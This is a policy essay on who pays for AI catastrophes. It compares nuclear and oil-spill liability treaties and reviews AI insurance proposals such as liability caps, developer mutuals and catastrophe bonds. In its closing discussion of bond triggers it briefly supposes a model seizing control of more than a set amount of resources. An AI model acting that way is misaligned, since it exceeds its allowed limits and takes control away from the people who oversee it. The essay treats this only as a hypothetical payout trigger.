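In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that they expected this to give institutions time to adapt. They also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email filters, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. On this view, courts and insurers should treat most AI harms as they treat other business risks.

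The cases above largely support them, because existing law could handle nearly all of those cases. CSIS supports them only in part. It finds that standard policies often still cover physical injury, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring, but thinks private insurers can't cover the largest correlated losses without government help. Its evidence on hacking counts against the idea that defenders will have time to adapt. By one estimate it cites, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and an attack that uses it fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

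People who worry about tail risk can accept that most harms are ordinary and still think the law should concentrate on the rare ones. Suppose AI causes 10,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and also has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, equivalent to 500,000 deaths at the earlier value of $10 million per death.

Ordinary incidents: 10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion a year

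Catastrophe: 0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion a year

There would be two million ordinary incidents for every catastrophe, yet catastrophes would account for 71% of the expected loss. Most AI harm would therefore look ordinary to someone counting incidents and catastrophic to someone adding up expected losses, even if they agreed on the facts.

The second conclusion depends on the 0.5%, which is invented.

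| Chance of the catastrophe per year | Its expected cost per year | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| 0.05% | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| 0.2% | $10 billion | 50% |
| 0.5% | $25 billion | 71% |
| 1% | $50 billion | 83% |

The answer changes at an annual chance of 0.2%, and we can't tell from experience whether the true figure is above or below that. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the annual chance were 0.5% and 99.5% likely if it were 0.05%, so they would barely help to tell the two apart. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

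Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Anyone can indeed make a catastrophe dominate the sum by choosing a large enough loss, but leaving it out amounts to using a figure of zero, which is no better supported. Insurers could at least better estimate the size of the loss. The US government already asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and an essay in AI Frontiers proposes doing the same for AI disasters. This would show which insurers could survive a given event, but not how likely the event is.

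Some decisions don't depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Better incident reporting would help insurers price coverage for the allergy chatbot and might also give warning of something worse. Disagreement about the probability matters more for expensive measures that only make sense if a catastrophe is reasonably likely, such as delaying a useful model for a year.

### When one model fails many firms

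Some failures would be too widespread for ordinary insurance but well short of catastrophic. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If one popular model started giving wrong answers about drug doses or loan applications, thousands of businesses could have the same problem at once.

Suppose the 10,000 incidents in the previous example all came from one faulty update. The total would still be $10 billion, and each victim would have an ordinary claim for $1 million. The insurance industry as a whole could absorb the loss, since insurers worldwide have paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in most recent years. But a specialist insurer with many of the affected customers might be unable to pay all their claims. It also might not recognize the risk in advance, because insurers often don't know which models their customers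 use.

The 2024 CrowdStrike failure is a partial precedent. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that it cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. CSIS thinks AI failures could spread further than ordinary cyber losses, which it describes as confined to one organisation's systems. But CrowdStrike's faulty update affected many organisations, so AI failures may differ from cyber losses only in degree.

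Unlike an outage, subtle unfairness in a model could go unnoticed for years. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs, sued the software company Workday because many employers used its tools to screen applicants. In 2025 a federal judge in California let him seek out other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim. If he wins, rejected applicants at hundreds of employers could have claims arising from one supplier's tools.

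Businesses that use a faulty model may recover little from its developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for copyright and similar claims. Its competitors offer comparable terms. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1 million could recover at most $60,000. If all 10,000 firms were in that position, the developer would owe them $600 million, or 6% of their losses. An injured member of the public could sue the developer for more because they haven't signed the contract.

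Specialist insurers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Trout and colleagues want the industry to offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but for now they advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. They also warn that an event with $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if frightened insurers then withdrew cover from everyone else. A business can reduce its own exposure by keeping a second developer's model ready, but that model may be overloaded if thousands of other businesses switch to it on the same day.

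## How nuclear and oil treaties pay for damage across borders

In the 1950s American insurers would offer a reactor owner only about $60 million of liability cover, far less than a bad accident could cost. Oil tankers were often owned by companies with a single ship, which was worth nothing after a wreck. Governments responded with special liability laws, and then with treaties, that set in advance who will pay, how much, and which court will hear the claims.

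### What the regimes have in common

Both regimes impose strict liability. A farmer whose milk contains radioactive iodine has to prove the loss and its source, but not that the plant's operator was at fault. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains that nuclear science is too complex for victims to be expected to prove fault.

Channelled liability directs all claims to one party, the reactor operator or the ship's owner. Victims then know whom to sue, and suppliers don't need their own policies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that this lets insurers commit more money. Suppose they are willing to risk $500 million on one meltdown. If the operator, the builder and the pump maker all needed cover, insurers would have to split that sum three ways, but with one liable party they can put it all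 into one policy.

The drawback is that a careless supplier may pay nothing. Influenced by the Bhopal disaster, India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from suppliers, and foreign reactor makers stayed away. India repealed the law in December 2025, and operators can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone meant to cause the damage.

The cap on liability is the most disputed part. The UK government argues that the cap encourages investment, because operators can insure a limited sum privately. Trout points out that liability has a limit anyway, since a company can't pay more than it owns. He argues that a cap well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability that nobody can collect. The insurance also covers damages the company couldn't pay itself, up to the amount of the policy.

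A single court has to divide the money, because courts in several countries could together award more than the cap. Under the nuclear treaties, claims are normally heard in the country where the accident happened, while under the oil treaties they are heard where the damage occurred. The World Nuclear Association's argument that the nuclear rule spares victims a long journey holds only for those who live near the reactor. A Danish farmer harmed by a Swedish reactor would have to sue in Sweden, whereas a Spanish fisherman harmed by oil from a Greek tanker can claim in Spain. The nuclear treaties do forbid the court to treat foreign victims worse than its own country's citizens.

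Many of these regimes also have a further fund, for claims larger than the liable party's limit.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The United States passed the first comprehensive nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in September 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes the deadlock that preceded it. Companies would not build reactors without protection from huge claims, insurers could not predict the damage, and the government did not want unlimited liability for a private business. Congress originally committed $500 million of government money to cover damage beyond the $60 million of private insurance. It later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

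Today each large plant must carry $500 million of insurance per site. For a site with one reactor, the premium averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays a share of the excess, called a "retrospective premium", of up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme includes 95 reactors, one of which has closed.

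$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums can raise the total to $16.3 billion. If damage exceeds that amount, Congress must decide whether to pay, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This gives owners a strong reason to watch one another. Trout cites a case in which the industry's own inspection institute got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the NRC the warnings that the managers had ignored.

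Victims might have to wait over six years for the second layer to be paid in full, because no reactor's owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year. That layer doesn't apply to reactors below 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors, where one policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant. The federal government would pay for further damage, but only up to a total of $560 million.

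No American nuclear accident has yet gone beyond the first layer of insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers' staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Some families did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Act got living expenses to evacuees quickly, but claims for more complicated losses took longer to resolve, and the last lawsuit ended only in 2003.

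### Paris, Vienna and the supplementary convention

The American law deals mainly with accidents in the United States. Three groups of treaties cover nuclear damage across borders. The table gives their limits for ordinary power reactors in 2026, when one SDR was worth about $1.40.

| Treaty | Members | Minimum operator liability | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as revised | 16 | €700 million | For the 13 members of the linked Brussels convention: state funds up to a total of €1.2 billion, then €300 million from all members |
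| Vienna Convention of 1963 | 48 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Revised Vienna Convention of 1997 | 17 | SDR 300 million, part of which the state may cover | None |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 12 | SDR 300 million, part of which the state may cover | SDR 117.9 million from all members |

Most members of the Paris Convention are in western Europe, while the Vienna Convention is open to any country. The Vienna Convention has 48 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (Vienna Convention)*. A 1988 protocol links the two conventions, so a victim in a Vienna country can claim for an accident in a Paris country if both countries have joined the protocol.

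These are minimums, and some countries require more. Germany does not cap operators' liability and requires €2.5 billion of financial security for a power plant, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation was meant to bring the rest of the world into one system. Its members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada, and Britain joined on 1 January 2026. The United States had trouble joining the older treaties because they make the operator the only party victims can sue, which American state law doesn't allow. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims can also sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays. The new convention makes an exception for this arrangement.

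Members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage promise to pay into its fund after an accident. About 90% of the contributions are based on members' reactor capacity. Half of the fund is normally reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. This is unusual and useful, but half of SDR 117.9 million is only about $83 million.

Changing these treaties is slow. Governments agreed to the current Paris limits in 2004, but the limits didn't take effect until 2022. In January 2026 the supplementary convention's members agreed to excuse countries without reactors from contributing. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that this would shrink the fund by SDR 3,756, or about £4,000. Even so, the change can't take effect until all 12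 members ratify it.

The nuclear treaties leave large gaps. China and South Korea belong to none of them, so if a Chinese reactor contaminated South Korean farmland, no treaty would determine who had to pay. Austria, which has no nuclear power but several neighbours that do, chose not to join. Its own law sets no limit on liability and lets Austrians sue operators and suppliers in Austrian courts. Those courts could award far more than the treaties allow, though collecting the money from a foreign operator might be difficult.

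### Fukushima

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, Japanese law made a nuclear operator's liability unlimited but required the plant's owner, TEPCO, to have only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security. By 25 April 2025, TEPCO had paid about ¥11.55 trillion in compensation, including some decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). That is about 96 times the required security, or about $77 billion at 150 yen to the dollar.

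The next table compares that bill with the money other regimes would guarantee for one accident. It assumes a euro is worth $1.15.

| Regime | Money available | Share of Fukushima's compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Security Japan required in 2011 | ¥120 billion | 1% |
| Supplementary convention, minimum plus fund | SDR 418 million | 0.8% |
| Paris and Brussels conventions, minimum | €1.5 billion | 2% |
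| Price-Anderson Act | $16.3 billion | 21% |

The Congressional Research Service calculates a higher American limit of $47.8 billion for an accident like Fukushima, because it counts the second layer once for each of the three reactors that released radiation. That would still leave more than a third of the bill unpaid.

TEPCO couldn't pay, so Japan created a state-backed body that gives it money as claims come in. By March 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.48 trillion from the body, in addition to ¥188.9 billion from the state under an earlier indemnity agreement, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies contribute to the body over time. In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover its money in the 2050 financial year at the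 earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price doesn't rise, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

This supports Trout's point that unlimited liability can mean little. But victims got far more than any treaty would have guaranteed, because Japan was rich enough to lend the money and chose to keep TEPCO in business. A poorer country might not have been able to.

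Some victims are still in court. On 2 September 2026, a court in Osaka awarded about ¥90 million to some of the 221 evacuees who had claimed ¥2.9 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It rejected their claim against the government, in line with a 2022 Supreme Court ruling. More than 12,000 people have joined similar lawsuits. Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove that TEPCO was careless, but they still have to prove how much they lost.

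The World Nuclear Association blames much of the cost on the government, which kept areas evacuated at radiation levels the association considers safe. The association has an obvious interest in that view, though long evacuations do cause harm. The dispute makes little difference to an insurer's risk, because a government will probably order people to leave after any large release, and somebody will have to pay for their hotels, homes and lost jobs.

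### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Sweden had to destroy reindeer meat. West Germany paid several hundred million marks to farmers and others who had lost income. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. The Soviet Union, which had been slow to warn its neighbours, paid none of these costs.

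The Soviet Union had not joined the Paris or Vienna Convention, so foreign victims of the Chernobyl accident had no treaty claim. Their governments could have argued that general international law required the Soviet Union to pay, but none brought a formal case. The law was uncertain, and several of those governments had reactors of their own and were reluctant to set a precedent.

Membership in the Vienna Convention might not have helped much. The convention lets countries cap an operator's liability at as little as $5 million, adjusted for the price of gold. With gold at $4,000 an ounce, that is about $570 million, but gold cost less than a tenth as much in 1986, so the minimum was then under $57 million. The treaty also didn't expressly cover preventive measures or purely economic losses, such as those of farmers banned from selling healthy-looking sheep. The 1997 revision widened the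 definition of damage for this reason. Ukraine, where Chernobyl stands, joined the original convention in 1996 and Russia joined in 2005, but neither has ratified the revision. Ukraine caps its operator's liability at SDR 150 million, or about $210 million.

### Do the caps subsidise nuclear power?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because owners don't pay to insure the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the public gets a guaranteed source of compensation in return. The World Nuclear Association defines any subsidy as the difference between the premiums for full and capped cover. It cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that this difference is probably less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

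The estimate depends mostly on how often serious accidents happen. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion and the American scheme pays $16 billion, leaving $84 billion uncovered. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, valued here at 10 cents each.

| Frequency per reactor | Uncovered loss per year | Per kilowatt-hour | Share of the electricity's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 years | $0.84 million | 0.01 cents | 0.1% |
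| Once in 10,000 years | $8.4 million | 0.1 cents | 1% |
| Once in 1,000 years | $84 million | 1 cent | 10% |

The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total and have had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. That suggests the middle row is the closest, although two accidents are very few to calculate a rate from, and modern American reactors may be safer than the ones that failed.

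An insurer would charge more than the average loss, for the same reasons that correlated cover was expensive in the earlier example of a thousand policies. The World Nuclear Association reports that insurers have suggested another $10 billion to $15 billion of cover would cost 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 1% to 2% of the electricity's value, for only a small part of the uncovered $84 billion. So by the association's definition, the subsidy is probably larger than the budget office's figure.

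The cap is worth less than this to an owner that could never pay $84 billion. The public would bear most of the uncovered loss with or without the cap, and abolishing it would mainly let victims claim the company's remaining assets. Requiring more insurance would help victims more, but it would also raise the price of nuclear electricity.

### Who pays for an oil spill

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, which reached both British and French beaches. The ship had a Liberian flag and an owner in Bermuda. British officials had to seize one of the owner's other ships in Singapore to get the owner into court. Governments agreed on a liability convention in 1969 and an international compensation fund in 1971. The versions now in force date from 1992.

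The shipowner pays first, whether or not anyone was careless, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship, from SDR 4.51 million for a small tanker to SDR 89.77 million for the largest. An owner who caused the damage deliberately or recklessly loses that limit. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Ports in member countries demand a certificate of insurance even from ships registered in countries that never joined (IOPC Funds, *Explanatory Note*, 2025), so a shipowner can't avoid the rules just by registering a ship in one of those countries.

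The second layer is the 1992 Fund, which brings the total to SDR 203 million. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the Fund, mostly after a spill, even if they had nothing to do with the ship. For 2024 the Fund asked them for £63 million, or about 4 pence per tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would have paid around £420,000.

The Fund also pays if the owner is bankrupt, uninsured or legally exempt, for instance because saboteurs caused the spill. It doesn't need to know which ship was responsible. When tar washed up on Israel's coast in 2021, nobody could prove which ship it came from, but the Fund agreed to pay because the evidence showed that it must have been a tanker.

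The third layer, the Supplementary Fund, raises the total to SDR 750 million, though no spill has yet needed it. In January 2026 the Supplementary Fund had 33 member countries, compared with 122 for the 1992 Fund, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026).

Suppose a tanker of 60,000 gross tons causes a spill with SDR 500 million of valid claims. The owner's liability limit is SDR 4.51 million for the first 5,000 gross tons plus SDR 631 for each additional gross ton.

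4,510,000 + (55,000 × 631) = SDR 39.2 million

| Source of money, in millions of SDR | Country in the 1992 Fund only | Country in both funds |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 1992 Fund | 163.8 | 163.8 |
| Supplementary Fund | 0 | 297 |
| Unpaid | 297 | 0 |
| Share of each claim paid | 41% | 100% |

A fisherman who lost SDR 10,000 would receive about SDR 4,060 in the first country and the full amount in the second. Under a voluntary agreement, shipowners would refund the Supplementary Fund SDR 148.5 million, half of what it paid, but this would not change the fisherman's compensation.

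### The *Erika* and the American exception

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast. The limit on compensation was SDR 135 million, then worth about €185 million, and nobody knew whether that would cover every claim. The 1992 Fund therefore began by paying half of each accepted claim. The French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to wait until everyone else had received their money. That allowed the Fund to pay 80% from 2001 and 100% from 2003. About 6,000 claimants received a total of around €130 million.

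Most hotel owners and fishermen had their compensation within about four years, but the criminal case took much longer. In September 2012, almost 13 years into the dispute, France's highest court upheld the convictions of Total and three other defendants and damages of about €200 million. The convention normally protects a charterer from such claims, but Total lost that protection because the court found it had been reckless. The spill helped persuade governments to create the Supplementary Fund.

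The United States never joined the oil funds. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, many members of Congress thought the international limits were too low. They also didn't want a treaty to override state laws, some of which made shipowners liable without limit. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 created a separate American fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, that could originally spend up to $1 billion on one spill. The country could afford its own fund because it imports and produces enough oil for the tax to finance it.

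### When a state pays

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the state that launches an object pays for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. The state is liable for private launches too, so the American government would have to compensate Canada if a SpaceX rocket fell on a Canadian town. The treaty doesn't cap compensation or require insurance. Only governments can present claims, not the victims themselves.

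In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs in just over three years, which was more than Chernobyl's foreign victims got. It helped that the debris could only have belonged to the Soviet Union. The sum was trivial for the Soviet state, so the case doesn't show that a government would pay a ruinous claim.

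### Could frontier AI meet the same conditions?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares, because damage from either could exceed what the industry can pay. That makes a similar regime for AI desirable, but governments created the nuclear and oil regimes under conditions that AI only partly shares.

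Reactor operators are few and each needs a licence, so a government can easily check that they have insurance. Thousands of tankers are in service, but governments can check their insurance when they dock. Frontier AI developers are also few, and a country could in principle demand proof of insurance before a company sells access to its model there. It couldn't do this for a model with public weights, because the copies don't pass through any checkpoint like a port.

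The cause of harm is also harder to identify with AI. Radiation detectors can trace a release to a reactor, and chemists can match oil on a beach to a ship's cargo. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Someone who designed a pathogen with a model's help would have good reason to delete the conversation. Even with a full record, a court would have to decide whether the criminal could have designed the pathogen with a textbook instead. The Israeli spill shows that a fund can pay without identifying the ship responsible, but that was possible only because the tar proved that the oil came from a tanker.

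Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their models, just as nuclear operators do when poor security lets someone cause harm. The nuclear treaties go further, because the operator is normally liable for sabotage even if its security was good. AI companies would resist such a rule more strongly than reactor owners did, since deliberate misuse is one of the main ways their products could cause a catastrophe.

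A treaty can make damage easier to measure by leaving some kinds out. The oil convention covers a fisherman's nets and lost income, but for damage to nature it covers only the cost of reasonable restoration. An AI treaty could similarly cover deaths, repairs and lost business. It would then exclude some of the harms Tran describes, such as a gradual loss of trust in information, which nobody knows how to price.

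Reactor companies wanted a cap on their liability so badly that they accepted strict liability in return. Frontier developers already sell their products around the world without such a deal. As long as victims struggle to prove that a model caused their loss, a cap is worth little to developers, and strict liability would cost them a great deal. The deal could become more attractive if courts start awarding large damages or if insurers keep excluding AI. Anthropic has warned investors that its insurance may not cover a catastrophe, which suggests that at least one developer would benefit from a cap.

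Governments also wanted reactors built and were willing to back them with public money. Tran doubts that AI provides the kind of public benefit that would justify this, and fears that taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. This is a fair objection to an open-ended guarantee. But governments that see AI as a strategic race may well offer one anyway, as the American government did for nuclear power in 1957.

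Governments don't always need a disaster to prompt them to create liability rules. Congress passed Price-Anderson five weeks before a fire at the Windscale reactor in England contaminated the surrounding farmland, and the original Paris and Vienna treaties came long before Chernobyl. The nuclear industry's demand for a cap on its liability was enough. The oil regime did require a disaster, the *Torrey Canyon* spill, and later disasters led governments to raise the limits in both fields. AI has had no comparable disaster, and its developers aren't asking for a treaty, so for now governments lack both of the usual reasons to negotiate one.

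An AI treaty would also need to include the countries where the developers are based. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and most other countries would join mainly as possible victims, with little to offer in return. The United States and China have both joined the Space Liability Convention, but neither belongs to the Paris or Vienna Convention. The 1992 Fund covers no American territory, and the only part of China it covers is Hong Kong.

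## Proposals for paying for AI catastrophes

No treaty settles who would have to pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, and the developer's insurance would probably cover only a small part of the damage. Since 2024, legal scholars and insurance specialists have suggested several ways to raise the money, none of which is law. Some deal with losses of billions of dollars, which companies and investors could share. Others deal with losses so large that a government can do little except charge developers for taking the risk.

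| Proposal | Who pays | When | Who or what sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | The developer and its insurers | Premiums every year, damages after an accident | Insurers |
| Developers' mutual | All its members | Before an accident, and possibly after it | The mutual |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for interest | They put up the money in advance | The bond market and a safety index |
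| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above a set amount | After an accident | Congress, if it charges at all |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | After a smaller accident | A court |
| Government indemnity | The developer, through a fee | At each training run | A survey of experts |
| International fund | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

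Trout compared AI with nuclear power and proposed a special rule for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by their cost, by the type of technical failure or by what they damage, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else.

Much would depend on the definition. The Price-Anderson Act has a similar category, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which operators lose most of their legal defences. In 1980 the NRC decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify, and it has never applied the category to any other accident. Trout's wording could cover an accident like Three Mile Island, but the developer would dispute how close it had come to a catastrophe.

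Trout suggests that a liability cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care. This is an argument against a higher cap only if the activity is worth the risk. He also thinks no company could buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, so even with a $200 billion cap, victims of a very large accident would depend on the developer's own assets for the rest.

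He wants insurance to be compulsory partly because of the "winner's curse". Suppose five developers each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, and the one with the lowest estimate releases it first. If the estimates are scattered around the truth, that developer has probably underestimated the danger. With compulsory insurance, it would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own.

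But insurers have no record of losses to base that estimate on. Trout expects them to work out how accidents could happen, as nuclear insurers do, and to inspect their customers. This will be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because engineers know roughly how often a pump or valve fails but have no such figures for the parts of a neural network.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would at least have a reason to assess risks correctly. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars for safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. The independent verification organisations in recent AI bills would have no such stake. But car insurers handle millions of claims a year, so they soon learn if a rating is wrong. An insurer of AI catastrophes could charge too little for decades and still look successful.

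In his 2025 article, Trout argued that the insurance requirement should apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits would do less good. He would also ban pure captive insurers like BP's.

If insurance were mandatory, the single specialised insurer Trout hopes for could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it. He suggests regulating premiums in case a monopoly overcharges, but a developer would also need some way to appeal against a refusal. His employer, AIUC, could gain business from a mandate.

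### The SAFE AI Act and other liability bills

Members of Congress are considering simpler liability rules. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

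Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a provision they call ambitious. The rule seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face well, since Hugging Face might struggle to recover its losses under existing law. It fits less well if a criminal uses a model to design a pathogen, because the model does as it was asked and the criminal causes the harm. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

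The outline also includes civil penalties, but these normally go to the government, not to victims. Unless Congress adds an insurance requirement, liability will do little to deter a developer from risking a disaster that would cost far more than the developer could pay.

The sponsors describe their bill as a floor, which leaves states free to pass stronger protections. Trout's plan would instead require Congress to override state law, because a cap has little effect if a state court can award more, and exclusive liability fails if a state lets victims sue the developer's business customers too. None of the three main bills on frontier AI overrides state law in this way.

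The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has published a summary of a model bill that also departs from Trout's plan. The bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers and leave victims' existing claims in place. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to customers or force victims into private arbitration. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help people whose harm stays hidden, such as applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that a separate proposal from Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It is called the CLAIM Act.

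Under any of these rules, victims could still find it hard to prove which model had harmed them.

### An insurer owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose that frontier developers share the risk through a mutual. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. As founders of AIUC, Dattani and Kvist share Trout's commercial interest.

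In an earlier article, Trout and colleagues used the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick, and it improved firefighters' equipment. But it later stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, and in 1784 some owners who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival that insured such houses. A mutual can enforce an unpopular rule only if its members can't easily leave, which is one reason Trout wants compulsory cover.

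Suppose five developers form a mutual, and each promises $10 billion if any of them has a disaster, for a total of $50 billion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, a member's expected cost is

5 × 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $50 million a year

Of each member's contribution, $40 million covers disasters at the other four companies, so each member has a good reason to watch the others. But if a member halves its own risk, the mutual saves $25 million a year and the member gets only $5 million of that. Equal contributions therefore weaken each company's reason to improve its own safety. The mutual would have to charge careless members more or threaten to expel them.

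A mutual with five members also can't spread a loss widely. After a nuclear accident, the owners of 95 reactors would pay up to about $158 million per reactor, whereas one AI disaster would cost every member of this mutual $10 billion. The members' share prices would probably be falling at the same time, making the money harder to raise. Agreements among rivals about which models are safe enough to release could also raise antitrust problems unless Congress allowed them.

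Shared residual liability, which the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describe, would impose this kind of sharing by law. If the firm responsible could not pay all the damages, the other frontier firms would have to pay the rest. This is expected to make them monitor each other, race less recklessly and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients. A careful company might reasonably object to paying for a rival it had no power to restrain. Unlike law firms, which can refuse to admit a reckless firm to their mutual, it could not choose whose damages it shared.

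### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers also raise money for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil propose similar bonds for AI catastrophes in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

A developer would set up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If the disaster happened, the company would release the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get it back. Unlike money promised by a mutual insurer's members, this money would be set aside before any accident.

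Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money per year. Investors want extra for taking an unfamiliar risk, so Reti and Weil add four to six times the expected loss, for a total cost of 10% to 14% a year. They suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million.

$50 million ÷ 14% ≈ $350 million

$50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

At 12% interest, the developers would pay as much in just over eight years as the bonds could pay out at most. The 2% is a guess, though, and an investor who thought the true figure was 10% would want far more interest. Even $500 million is only half of California's threshold for a catastrophe and a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and investors came to trust them.

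The contract also has to define what triggers a payout, and Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. A court award is accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could then pay for a careless one's accident. They suggest a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

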